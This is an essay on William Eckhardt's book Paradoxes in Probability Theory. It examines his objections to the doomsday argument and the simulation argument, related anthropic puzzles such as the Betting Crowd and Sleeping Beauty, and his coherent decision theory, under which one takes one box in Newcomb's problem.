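# William Eckhardt's Paradoxes in Probability Theory on the Doomsday Argument and Newcomb's Problem

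## The book and the doomsday argument it attacks

William Eckhardt's *Paradoxes in Probability Theory* (2012) is a 79-page book about seven puzzles in which ordinary reasoning about chance seems to lead to absurd conclusions. Two of them, the doomsday argument and Newcomb's problem, have large literatures. According to the doomsday argument, humanity is more likely to end early than we thought, because our place in the order of human births would be very early if humanity had a long future. In Newcomb's problem, you choose whether to take one box or two from a predictor who has already filled them according to a forecast of your choice. Eckhardt rejects the doomsday argument and sides with those who take only one box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that there are "no probability paradoxes, only probability fallacies", and that elementary probability is enough to expose the fallacies.

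Eckhardt came to these questions from outside academic philosophy. He took a master's degree in mathematics in 1970 at the University of Chicago, where he worked closely with Saunders Mac Lane, and stayed on for a doctorate in mathematical logic. He told Collins in *William Eckhardt*, a Futures Magazine interview, that in 1973 he and his adviser were disagreeing about the direction of his dissertation when a school friend, Richard Dennis, suggested taking a little time off on the trading floor. Eckhardt never returned to the doctorate. In the mid-1980s the two friends taught their trading systems to a group who became famous in the business as the "Turtles", according to FIA's *William R. Eckhardt*, a hall-of-fame entry by the futures industry's trade association. Eckhardt has had his own trading firm since 1991.

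Alongside his trading, Eckhardt published two papers attacking the doomsday argument in the form that the philosopher John Leslie gave it. "Probability Theory and the Doomsday Argument" appeared in *Mind* in 1993, and "A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1997. Lovell (2018), in *Eckhardt Trading Company*, a profile of the firm, reports that neither the doomsday papers nor the book has any relevance to its trading systems.

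The book covers seven puzzles in three parts. "Anthropic Fallacies" concerns what we can infer from our own existence or position. It covers the doomsday argument, the Betting Crowd (a dice game in which each player will probably win although most players lose) and the simulation argument, about the chance that we live in a computer simulation. "Dilemmas of Cooperation" covers Newcomb's problem, a version of it with an open box, and a card experiment involving the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. "Mystifying Envelopes" covers only the two envelopes puzzle. The book does not include Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle that often comes up in disputes about the doomsday argument.

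According to the mathematician Olle Häggström, who reviewed the book for the American Mathematical Society, five of the puzzles predate it, and Eckhardt devised the other two to clarify them. In *Sju paradoxer* (2013), a blog post about that review, Häggström calls the book a pleasure to read and its solutions "mostly controvertible". He borrows the word from Eckhardt, who says in the Newcomb chapter that he is looking for an incontrovertible argument and then adds, in brackets, "Of course it will be controverted."

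The two-envelope problem is the clearest example of the method. Someone offers you two sealed envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other, and you pick one, which holds a sum X. The other holds either 2X or X/2, each with probability one half, so on average it holds ½ × 2X + ½ × X/2 = 1.25X, and swapping appears to gain you 25%. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The error is that X stands for the smaller sum when the other envelope holds 2X and for the larger sum when it holds X/2. If the smaller sum is s, swapping gains you s when you hold s and loses you s when you hold 2s. These cases are equally likely, so the expected gain is zero. If you open your envelope first, as in the version Ashbacher (2012) describes in a review of *Paradoxes in Probability Theory*, X does stand for a single amount. The error is then in the probability of one half, because no probability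 distribution over the possible sums can make double and half equally likely for every amount you might find.

If all seven puzzles came apart this easily, the book would have few opponents. The doomsday argument does not.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it. Leslie put it into print in 1989, and the physicists Richard Gott and H. B. Nielsen came up with their own versions. Nick Bostrom tells this history and names thirteen distinguished supporters in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Bostrom thinks the argument fails in the end, but he also thinks most of the many attempts to refute it fail, so he takes care to state it in its strongest form.

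Gott's version is simple. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls within the middle 95% of the thing's lifetime. In that case its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and it stood for another twenty years, well inside the range. If we measure time in human births, and there have been about 60 billion so far, the same rule gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births still to come. Bostrom objects that the rule ignores everything else we know. Someone who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, and has a truckload of explosives, should not forecast its future from its age, and we too know a good deal that is relevant to how long humanity will last.

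Leslie's version allows for that knowledge. If humanity spreads through the galaxy and survives for millions of years, a person alive today might be among the first 0.00001 per cent of all humans. If humanity soon dies out, the same person is quite ordinary, because population has grown so fast that a sizeable share of all the humans so far are alive now. (Leslie says this share could be as much as 30 per cent; Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, puts it at about 10 per cent.) Leslie holds that, without evidence to the contrary, one should think of one's position as "fairly typical rather ...", and this counts in favour of the short future.

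How much it counts is a matter for Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the evidence comes in. Multiply the prior by the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. Do this for every hypothesis, then rescale the products so that they sum to one. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

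P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Bostrom illustrates the argument with two identical-looking urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 up in each urn. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so the probability that you have the small urn rises from 50% to 99.999%. Eckhardt told Collins that his firm wants at least 1,800 examples before it makes a trade, but one ball is enough here because number 7 is 100,000 times as likely to be drawn from the small urn as from the large one.

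The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people. Your birth rank is your place in the order of all human births, about 60 billion for anyone now alive, and the number of balls in the urn corresponds to the number of humans who will ever live. This substitution relies on the self-sampling assumption, Bostrom's rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. The reference class is the group you imagine being drawn from, such as all humans or all observers, including aliens. If it is all humans, and there will be n of them altogether, then your chance of having any given rank from 1 to n is 1/n. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), identifies this step as the source of the trouble. Eckhardt calls the premise behind it the human randomness assumption.

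With 1/n as the probability of the evidence, the calculation is short. Take each hypothesis about the total number of humans, divide its prior by that total, and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

P(total n | rank r) = [P(n) / n] ÷ Σ [P(m) / m],

where the sum runs over every total m that is at least as large as r. Bostrom works it through for two totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion, with a prior of 5% on the smaller. To keep the figures readable, the third column below counts totals in units of 200 billion.

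| Humans who will ever live | Prior | Prior divided by total | Probability given birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5% | 0.05 / 1 = 0.05 | 98.1% |
| 200 trillion | 95% | 0.95 / 1,000 = 0.00095 | 1.9% |

Someone who gave the small total one chance in twenty should now regard it as nearly certain. Under that total, about 140 billion births would remain, and a steady population of 12 billion people living 80 years each would take a little over nine centuries to produce them.

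The exact birth rank hardly affects the result. It only rules out totals that we have already passed, so the answer would be the same for the ten-thousandth human as for the 199-billionth. The result depends heavily on the priors. If the small total had started with a probability of one in a thousand, it would have ended at about one half; if it had started at one in a million, it would have ended at about one in a thousand. With more than two hypotheses, smaller totals still gain probability relative to larger ones, whatever the priors. Leslie stresses that the argument shifts the probabilities without settling which total is correct, and he hopes that people who accept it will work harder to reduce the risk, for instance through nuclear disarmament or a watch for approaching meteors.

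The argument therefore depends on the 1/n. Nobody drew us from an urn, and nobody has ever known all about asteroids and nuclear weapons while having no idea when in human history they were living. In his best defence of the step, Bostrom imagines a stubborn man, Mr Simpson, who has drawn ball number 7 and still rates the two urns as equally likely. We can ask him what chance he would have given to number 7 before he looked, had he known that the urn held ten balls. If he answers "one in ten", he has committed himself to the usual calculation, since the order in which he considers his evidence should not affect his conclusion.

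A defender of the doomsday argument wants to ask the same question about birth rank. Bostrom concedes that this requires describing a situation in which you have all your actual evidence about the risks to humanity but no idea of your rank. It is unclear whether there is such a situation. Bostrom considers a universe with a million intelligent species. There you would not know your rank among all observers, but you would still know that you were roughly the 60-billionth human, and you could refuse to spread your probabilities evenly over the ranks within your own species. I think this is the weakest point in the case for doomsday, and Eckhardt's objection is close to it.

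Another worry is how to choose the reference class. Leslie replies that the choice is like deciding where to draw the boundary of a vague word such as "red". If you want to know how many red balls an urn holds, you may draw the line between red and orange wherever you like, provided you sort your sample by the same line. Likewise, you may count our distant three-armed descendants as human or leave them out, and the choice only changes which group's future you are asking about. Olum gives an example that this reply does not obviously answer. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans in numbered rooms if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he creates the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees in further rooms. You are one of the humans. By the self-sampling assumption, the probability of heads is 99% if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 50% if they do not. The probability you assign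 to heads therefore depends on the mental powers of chimpanzees, even though you already know you are human.

### The self-indication assumption

Olum's own answer to the doomsday argument keeps the division by n but first multiplies by n. If far more people exist in one possible future than in another, there are far more ways for you to be among them, so the mere fact that you exist is evidence for the larger number. Under this principle, called the self-indication assumption, one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers that exist on them. The physicist Dennis Dieks had discussed the idea earlier.

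In the example above, the larger future has a thousand times as many people as the smaller one. On this reasoning, taking your existence into account first lowers the probability of the smaller future from 5% to about 0.005%. Taking your birth rank into account then raises its odds by the same factor of a thousand, which returns the probability to exactly 5%. The two adjustments cancel for any priors and any totals, because the first multiplies by n and the second divides by n. The risk of extinction is therefore whatever the evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids already suggested.

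The two assumptions give different answers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that erases her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she does not know which day it is, and the problem is to find the probability she should give to heads. Her wakings are treated as the observers. On the self-sampling assumption, if the reference class contains only the wakings in the experiment, waking gives her no evidence about the coin and the answer is one half. On the self-indication assumption, tails has twice the weight because it brings two wakings, and the answer is one third. If she then learns that it is Monday, the self-sampling answer rises to two thirds, a small doomsday shift towards the shorter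 experiment. The self-indication answer rises only to one half, the ordinary chance for a fair coin.

To decide between the assumptions, Olum imagines a large pool of volunteers in separate waiting rooms. An experimenter tosses a coin and moves ten of them into numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. If she picks them all at random, being picked is strong evidence for tails, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the probability of heads back to one half. If she has promised to include you either way, being picked is no evidence about the coin, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% probable. Everyone can agree on both calculations, but there is a dispute over whether coming into existence is more like the first experiment or the second.

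Olum chooses the random one because everybody in the rooms should be able to reason alike. A guarantee would make you a special case, since you had to exist however the coin fell and many others did not. Olum also argues from continuity, using an example in which tails produces ten billion people and heads produces a smaller number that you know. Under self-sampling, before you see a room number, the probability of heads stays at one half as that smaller number shrinks from billions to a hundred to one, then drops abruptly to zero when the number reaches zero. Under self-indication, the probability falls smoothly.

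These are good arguments, but the self-indication assumption has problems. It treats existing as a lottery that one might have lost, which is odd because there was never a pool of possible people to draw from. Worse, the same reasoning applies beyond the human future. If two theories of the universe fit the observations equally well, but one has a trillion times as many observers, a believer in self-indication must favour that one by a trillion to one before anyone has run an experiment to separate them. Many who find the doomsday argument incredible find this no better. Eckhardt's solution does not require the assumption. Olum grants that a birth rank is like a random draw and then corrects for it, whereas Eckhardt denies that there is any draw.

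## Are we random humans? Eckhardt's objection and the replies

Eckhardt blames the doomsday argument's conclusion on the human randomness assumption, the premise that you are equally likely to have any birth rank among all humans who will ever live. His two objections concern the choice of reference class and the influence of the future on the present.

You are a human, a primate and a mammal, but Eckhardt points out that you cannot be both a random human and a random mammal. A random draw from all humans always gives a human, whereas a random draw from all mammals would nearly always give something else, very likely a rodent. Nothing about you singles out one of these classes as the one you were drawn from. Mark Greenberg makes a related complaint in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, an essay in the London Review of Books, that we easily mistake whatever is haphazard, or merely near at hand, for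 a random sample.

One reply is that the classes fit inside one another. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that you can run the doomsday argument for *Homo sapiens* and for the whole genus *Homo* at the same time. If there will be S members of the species and H members of the genus, the two calculations are linked by

(S / H) × (1 / S) = 1 / H.

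The first factor is the share of the genus that belongs to the species, and the second is your share of the species. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question.

The arithmetic is right, but the forecast for humanity can still change if we treat ourselves as random mammals instead of random humans. Suppose we know that 200 quadrillion other mammals will live, however long humans last. If you are a random human, your birth rank favours a total of 200 billion humans over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000. If you are a random mammal, your chance of being this particular mammal is one in 200.0002 quadrillion if there are 200 billion humans, and one in 200.2 quadrillion if there are 200 trillion. The factor drops to 1.001, and the doomsday shift almost vanishes. To restore it, we would have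 to assume that the number of other mammals is proportional to the number of humans, which is hard to believe.

Bostrom accepts a similar result for aliens in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. Suppose we knew that ours was one of two million civilisations, half of which end after 200 billion members and half after 200 trillion. Self-sampling would first make it 1,000 times more likely that ours is large, because most observers live in the large civilisations. Our early birth rank would then cancel that factor exactly. Bostrom adds that merely suspecting that aliens exist does not block the doomsday conclusion, because our early rank would then be evidence that most civilisations are short-lived.

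### Can a birth rank depend on later births?

Under the human randomness assumption, your chance of having a given birth rank is 1/n, where n includes everyone born after you. The number of births in the year 5000 therefore affects the probability of a rank that was already settled when you were born. Eckhardt argues that your rank could depend on later births in this way only through retrocausality, the influence of a later event on an earlier one. He accepts some non-causal links in Newcomb's problem, which he calls mimetic correlation, but there the predictor's knowledge of the player explains them.

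Without the assumption that we are random humans, Bayes' theorem leaves the priors unchanged. Your rank is about 60 billion whether humanity ends next century or in a million years, so that rank has the same probability under every hypothesis that allows for at least that many people. In his 1997 paper, Eckhardt compares human history to a machine that ejects numbered tokens in order, one per minute, and stops after either 50 or 100. When token 7 comes out in the seventh minute, you learn nothing about when the machine will stop, because token 7 would have come out then in either case.

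Leslie replies to the charge of retrocausality that the total may already have a definite value. If the world is deterministic, present conditions fix how many humans there will ever be, and the imaginary urn is already full. He concedes that the argument is much weaker if the world is indeterministic. But even determinism would not be enough, because the doomsday argument needs a connection between the total and your rank, and a fixed total doesn't provide one. If the factory had set Eckhardt's machine to 50 or 100 in advance, token 7 would still be no evidence about the setting.

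Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, describes a machine that does have such a connection. It holds either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls, secretly picks one at random, then ejects the balls in order from number 1 until it reaches the one it picked. If it stops at number 5, you should favour 10 balls over 1,000 by 100 to 1. Franceschi is right that a rank can follow the order of time and still be random. However, the shift towards 10 balls comes entirely from the secret pick, and nothing in human history seems to correspond to that pick.

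Franceschi gives more weight to Eckhardt's question of how a random selection could take account of people not yet born. He models it with an urn that holds ten balls when you draw from it. After your draw, someone adds another 990 if a coin has landed heads, so your draw gives you no evidence about the coin. Franceschi sees no objective way to choose between this urn and one that held all its balls from the start, so he gives each a probability of one half. He then divides each half equally according to whether a more advanced human subspecies will appear. He finds only one of the four cases frightening: the urn held all its balls from the start and we have no successors. He therefore puts the probability of the frightening outcome at no more than 1/4.

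I don't think this works as an estimate of risk. No evidence supports either division into halves, and a compromise is not necessarily reassuring. In Bostrom's example, the midpoint between the 5% prior and the 98.1% doomsday figure is above 50%.

Bostrom rejects the demand for a causal process altogether. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, he replies to George Sowers, who published an objection much like Eckhardt's in 2002. Bostrom says the random sampling is a metaphor for how to distribute your beliefs when you are unsure of your own position, and that nobody supposes a "time-traveling quantum stork" scattered us across history. If 30% of people carry some DNA sequence with no visible effects, and you have never been tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, however the sequence spread.

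To apply this to birth ranks, Bostrom imagines that you have forgotten yours. A bomb at the centre of the Earth will kill everyone after either 100 billion or 100 trillion births. If you learned that your rank was above 100 billion, you would know that the larger total was right. Learning that your rank is below 100 billion must therefore count in favour of the smaller total. Otherwise, learning your rank could only raise your confidence in the larger total, and you should have raised it already. This reasoning does not assume any influence from the future.

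This is a good answer to the retrocausality objection, although we do know our rank. Bostrom also finds a respectable way to refuse the shift. Suppose a coin is tossed, and people are put in the first ten of a hundred cells if it lands tails, or in all hundred if it lands heads. They learn their cell numbers at noon. In the morning, being in cell 7 is ten times as probable if the coin landed tails as if it landed heads, so someone who sees the number 7 at noon seems to have to give tails a probability of 10/11. But this person has also lost the information that they do not know their cell. They may now limit their reference class to people who know their cell number and are still unsure about the coin. One tenth of that class is in cell 7 whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at one half.

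Bostrom regards both choices of reference class as reasonable and calls the doomsday argument inconclusive. This is close to Eckhardt's position in practice, although he would not call the shift reasonable for anyone. Brewer and colleagues keep the probability of 1/n, also without assuming a literal lottery. They imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories, but who cannot predict which of n observers the user will be. The professor should use 1/n, but it is less clear why the user should, since the user knows when they were born.

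### The Betting Crowd

Self-sampling leads to strange results when the number of future people still depends on chance. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* describes a case in which Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under the self-sampling assumption, Adam can be almost certain that the deer will come, because otherwise he and Eve would be the first two of billions of people. Bostrom denies that this would give Adam magical powers, but the assumption still gives Adam reason to expect the deer.

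Eckhardt's Betting Crowd is a non-lethal version of Leslie's Shooting Room, in which the losers die. One person enters a room and bets that a pair of fair dice will not come up double sixes. If the bet wins, that person leaves and a much larger crowd comes in to make the same bet. This repeats until the dice come up double sixes, when everyone in the room loses and the game ends. In the book, each crowd is ten times as large as all the earlier crowds together, so the last one makes up 10/11 of the players. If each were nine times as large, the share would be 90%. Each player has a 1/36 chance of losing, yet the house can truthfully announce in advance that about 90% of all players will lose.

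A version that stops after three crowds, of 1, 9 and 90 people, makes it easier to see how both figures can be right.

| How the game ends | Probability | Players | Losers | Share who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double sixes on the first roll | 2.8% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Double sixes on the second roll | 2.7% | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Double sixes on the third roll | 2.6% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| No double sixes | 91.9% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

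At least 90% of the players lose in every game that ends on double sixes. But most games end without double sixes, and in those all hundred players win. On average, a game has 94.8 players and 2.63 losers, so the expected number of losers is exactly 1/36 of the expected number of players. The 90% figure comes from counting only the games that end on double sixes.

Now suppose the first player reasons as the doomsday argument recommends, with all the players as the reference class. A player is certain to be number 1 if the game ends at once, but has only a 1/10 or 1/100 chance of it if the game goes on. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of about 70% that fair dice, not yet thrown, will come up double sixes. This is a numerical version of Eckhardt's retrocausality objection, and I find it more persuasive than his general statement of it.

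The example also weakens a common defence of the doomsday argument. Bostrom notes in *Invalid Objections* that if everybody guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right. In every game that the house wins, at least 90% of the players would also be right if they guessed that they would lose. But anyone who made that guess each time they played would be wrong 35 times out of 36. Similarly, if population keeps growing until a catastrophe, most humans will have lived shortly before it, but no generation can infer from this that the catastrophe is close.

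Without a limit on the number of crowds, the house is certain to win eventually, so the last row of the table disappears. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, a paper from the University of Memphis, criticises Eckhardt's treatment of this case. Suppose all the players meet after the game and count one another before anyone announces the results. Eckhardt says that players should not consider themselves random "until the game series is over", which suggests that at this meeting each should put the chance of having lost at about 90%. But the players know beforehand that they will meet. It makes little sense for them to put the chance of losing at 1/36 now if they know they will put it at about 90% later, whatever the head count turns out to be.

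The three-crowd game has no such conflict. If the house draws its players from a pool of 100 people, a player will find 100 people at the meeting 99.7% of the time, and will then have only a 2.5% chance of having lost. Averaged over all possible meetings, the chance of having lost is again 1/36.

Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The shooting-room paradox and conditionalizing on measurably challenged sets*, defend the same figure for the endless game. They show that only the argument for 1/36 is valid if probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Countable additivity rules out treating every place in an endless queue of players as equally likely. If we allow non-standard probabilities, which let every place be equally likely, they find that both arguments are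 legitimate and the probability can rise from 1/36 to 0.9.

*Unbounded Expectations* objects to both versions. A particular round has room for only a limited number of people. If everyone in an endless queue gives the same positive probability to playing in that round, a bookmaker can offer a large enough group bets that each member thinks fair but that lose the group money overall. The non-standard version gives a player one chance in 360 of being in the last crowd to win, but the dice odds give about one in 37, since that player's crowd must win (35/36) and the next must lose (1/36).

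The paper attributes the paradox to the average number of players, which is infinite even though every game ends. With crowds of 1, 9, 90 and so on, the average is infinite whenever a crowd's chance of winning is at least 1/10. If the players win only on double sixes, the average falls to about 1.35, and the probabilities before and after the game agree. I think this supports Eckhardt, because as long as there is some limit to how many humans could ever live, our situation is closer to the three-crowd game, where 1/36 is correct throughout.

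Another difference is that we know the odds for dice but not for extinction. Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, a mailing-list post, accepts the game as a counterexample to the doomsday argument but suspects that the argument may still have force for people as ignorant as we are. He suggests a game in which the house is equally likely to win on double sixes only or on any double, and leaves the details to others. With three crowds and a pool of 100 people, the average chance of losing starts at 9.7%. When the house calls you in, it falls to 8.7%, because games under the double-sixes rule last longer and use more players. If you then see that you are alone in the room, it returns to 9.7%. Olum gets the same cancellation from the self-indication assumption. It is uncontroversial in the game because the pool really does include people who might not have played.

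### The simulation argument

Eckhardt makes the same objection to Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argues that if advanced civilisations run enormous numbers of computer simulations of people like us, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated, so we probably are too. The only alternatives he allows are that almost no civilisations reach that stage or that almost none of those that do run such simulations. Eckhardt objects that moving from "most" to "probably us" again requires treating us as a random draw, this time from a population of real and simulated people. If we are the original humans, the simulations lie in our future, and their number cannot affect whether we are simulated.

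Eckhardt's case is weaker against the simulation argument. We know our birth rank, but we do not know whether we live in a simulation, so we are in the position of someone who has never had the DNA test. The argument also does not require the future to influence the past, because if we are simulated, the people who built the simulation came before us. One can still doubt that simulated people would have experiences like ours, or that anyone will make them in such numbers, but those doubts are not about random sampling.

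### Estimating the risk of extinction

If Eckhardt is right about birth ranks, estimates of the risk of human extinction have to rest on evidence about particular threats, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. These estimates vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about one in six for extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points of that from AI. It also cites a mean forecast of 5% on the prediction platform Metaculus as of March 2026.

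Supporters of the doomsday argument need such estimates too, because Bostrom insists that the priors can come only from an assessment of actual dangers. But the argument then makes an important disagreement about those priors almost disappear. With the factor of 1,000 from his example, a prior of 5% becomes 98.1% and a prior of one in six becomes 99.5%. On Eckhardt's view, the disagreement remains as large as it was, and the way to settle it is to learn more about the threats.

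In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen tries to revive the argument without birth ranks. He agrees that the original fails, because he thinks your birth rank is no evidence about the total number of humans once you know that you occupy a place in space and time that exactly one observer would occupy on either hypothesis. He replaces birth rank with importance, measured by how much difference a person could expect to make to the whole of history. Suppose that we live in a uniquely dangerous period, when 10 billion people can affect whether humanity survives. We are then in the most important 10% if there will be 100 billion humans in all, but in the most important 0.01% if there will be 100 trillion. Being in the top 0.01% seems far less likely in advance, so a 5% prior for the smaller total again rises to about 98%.

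Mogensen argues that reasoning from importance avoids the flaw he finds in reasoning from birth rank, but Eckhardt's objection still applies because the calculation treats us as random members of the whole human population, including people not yet born. Mogensen suggests that those who accept this sampling can instead avoid the conclusion by becoming much less confident that anyone alive today can affect the long-run future.

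## Why Eckhardt takes one box in Newcomb's problem

Like the doomsday argument, Newcomb's problem links something already settled to a future event, but here Eckhardt accepts the link and thinks you should act on it.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In front of you are a transparent box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. You can take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all this, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time.

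Häggström's wording, which appears in the American Mathematical Society blog post *Newcomb's Paradox* (2013), makes clear that the predictor is right 90% of the time both for people who take one box and for people who take two. Without this condition, if 90% of players took one box, a predictor could be right 90% of the time by forecasting one box for everybody, and the forecast would not depend on anything about you.

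### The evidential and causal answers

Evidential decision theory says to take the act whose performance would be the best news about outcomes. If you learned that you were about to take one box, you could be 90% confident that it held the million. The expected values are

one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

two boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory lets the probabilities of outcomes depend on an act only through causation, not merely because the act is evidence. Your choice cannot change what is in the closed box. If x is the probability that the million is there, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000x and taking both is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever the value of x.

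*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) repeats a version by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the causal case vivid. On Monday, a psychologist meets you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist predicted whether you would accept it, and paid $1,000,000 into your account only if the prediction was that you would refuse. Refusing the bill on Monday looks like throwing away $1,000.

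Evidential theorists often ask why causal theorists end up poorer if they are so clever. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) quote two replies in *The philosopher's paradox*. Allan Gibbard and William Harper say that the game rewards people whom the predictor expects to be irrational. David Lewis complains that two-boxers "were never given any choice about whether to have a million". In a survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers (2023), reported in the slides *newcomb paradox again*, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

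Causal and evidential decision theorists both accept that you should choose an act over another if it does better in every possible state of the world, provided the states are independent of your act. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the two theories differ over the kind of independence this requires. The contents of the closed box are causally but not probabilistically independent of your choice, so only causal theorists can use this principle to argue for taking both boxes.

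The usual evidence against the evidential theory comes from other cases. In a story by Gibbard and Harper, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife, which would be unjust. He has learned that charismatic kings tend to act justly and keep their thrones, while uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and lose theirs in revolts. Uncharismatic kings provoke these revolts by their ignoble bearing, which they cannot change, and not by their unjust acts. Solomon does not know which kind of king he is.

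Suppose half of all kings are charismatic. Of these, 90% abstain from affairs with other men's wives, and 90% keep their thrones whether or not they abstain. For uncharismatic kings, both figures are 10%. Then 82% of the kings who abstain keep their thrones, compared with 18% of those who do not. If the throne is worth $1,000,000 to Solomon and the affair is worth $1,000, the evidential theory values abstaining at $820,000 and sending for the woman at $181,000. But abstaining would only be evidence that he is charismatic, and would not help him keep his throne.

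Evidential theorists answer with the tickle defence. Solomon can already feel how strongly he is tempted. If temptation is the sign of an uncharismatic king, he already has that evidence, and giving in adds nothing to it. Greene leaves open whether any version of this defence is sound. If one is, evidential theory gives the right answer in Solomon's case, and there is less need for a new theory.

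The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty. In the original story, two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other, but the dilemma can also be stated with Newcomb's sums. Two players sit in separate rooms. Each can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves it. Whatever the other player does, you gain $1,000 by taking the money (defecting). But if you both defect, you each get only $1,000, while if you both leave the money (cooperate), you each get $1,000,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the two players are likely to think alike, the conditional probabilities favour cooperating and the causal probabilities favour defecting.

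Eckhardt considers a version with two equal-sized tribes, in which 90% of one tribe cooperate and 90% of the other defect. Each player is paired with a member of their own tribe, but nobody knows which tribe they belong to. The figures are the same as Solomon's: 82% of cooperators meet another cooperator, compared with 18% of defectors. Cooperating is a sign that you come from the cooperative tribe, but it doesn't affect the other player's choice.

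### Coherent decision theory

Eckhardt wants to keep the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem and the causal answer to Solomon's. His coherent decision theory begins with an imaginary experiment in which every player gets an adviser at random and must follow the adviser's recommendation. The random assignment serves much the same purpose as in a drug trial, where doctors use it so that healthier patients don't end up with one drug more often than the other.

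Solomon's adviser might tell him to abstain because kings who abstain tend to keep their thrones. But if kings abstain because their advisers tell them to, half of those who abstain are charismatic, as are half of those who send for the woman, and both groups keep their thrones 50% of the time. The adviser then has no reason to recommend abstinence, and Solomon might as well have the affair. Such advice fails Eckhardt's requirement of coherence, which is that a recommendation must still be best when people follow it because an adviser recommended it.

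In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what the player will do, and Eckhardt assumes that it can also do this for players who obey advisers. On that assumption, players whose advisers say "one box" average $900,000, and players whose advisers say "two boxes" average $101,000. The link between choice and box contents is not causal, but it persists under the random assignment, as Eckhardt requires of a mimetic correlation.

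A causal theorist will ask why a noncausal link should matter to your choice. Eckhardt answers with a second game, in which the choice does seem to cause the outcome. A clerk waits until you have chosen, with instructions to put $1,000,000 in the closed box if you chose only that box and to leave it empty if you chose both. The clerk sometimes makes mistakes, on exactly the same rounds as the predictor in Newcomb's game.

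| Your choice | Predictor and clerk | Closed box | Payoff in either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both right | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both wrong | Empty | $0 |
| Two boxes | Both right | Empty | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | Both wrong | Full | $1,001,000 |

The two games pay the same on every round in which you play them the same way. Eckhardt calls this outcome alignment, and his principle is that you should play games in outcome alignment alike. In the clerk's game, even a causal theorist would take one box, because doing so has a 90% chance of getting the clerk to put $1,000,000 in it. Eckhardt concludes that you should take one box in Newcomb's game too.

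The advisers have to be introduced before the alignment principle is applied, because otherwise the principle would lead Solomon to the wrong choice. We could invent a clerk who decides whether to start a revolt after seeing what Solomon does, and who makes mistakes only in the rounds where a king's fate breaks the usual pattern. Solomon should abstain in that game, so the alignment principle would wrongly imply that he should abstain in the original story. Once advisers choose at random for the kings, the matching clerk follows instructions only half the time, and Solomon gains nothing by abstaining.

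### When one-boxing wins

The 90% is far more accuracy than the argument needs. Let p be the predictor's success rate with players who take one box, and q the success rate with players who take two. One-boxing has the higher expected value when

1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q),

which simplifies to

p + q > 1.001.

In Newcomb's problem, p + q is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the two rates are equal, taking one box is better whenever they are above 50.05%. A predictor who forecasts one box for everybody has p = 1 and q = 0. The sum is then 1, so you should take both boxes.

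The same test applies to the other two cases. For Solomon, p is the proportion of abstaining kings who keep their thrones, and q is the proportion of the others who lose theirs. For the tribes, p is the proportion of cooperators who meet a cooperator, and q is the proportion of defectors who meet a defector. With advisers, all four proportions are 50%, so p + q is 1 in both cases, and therefore Solomon should send for the woman and the players should defect.

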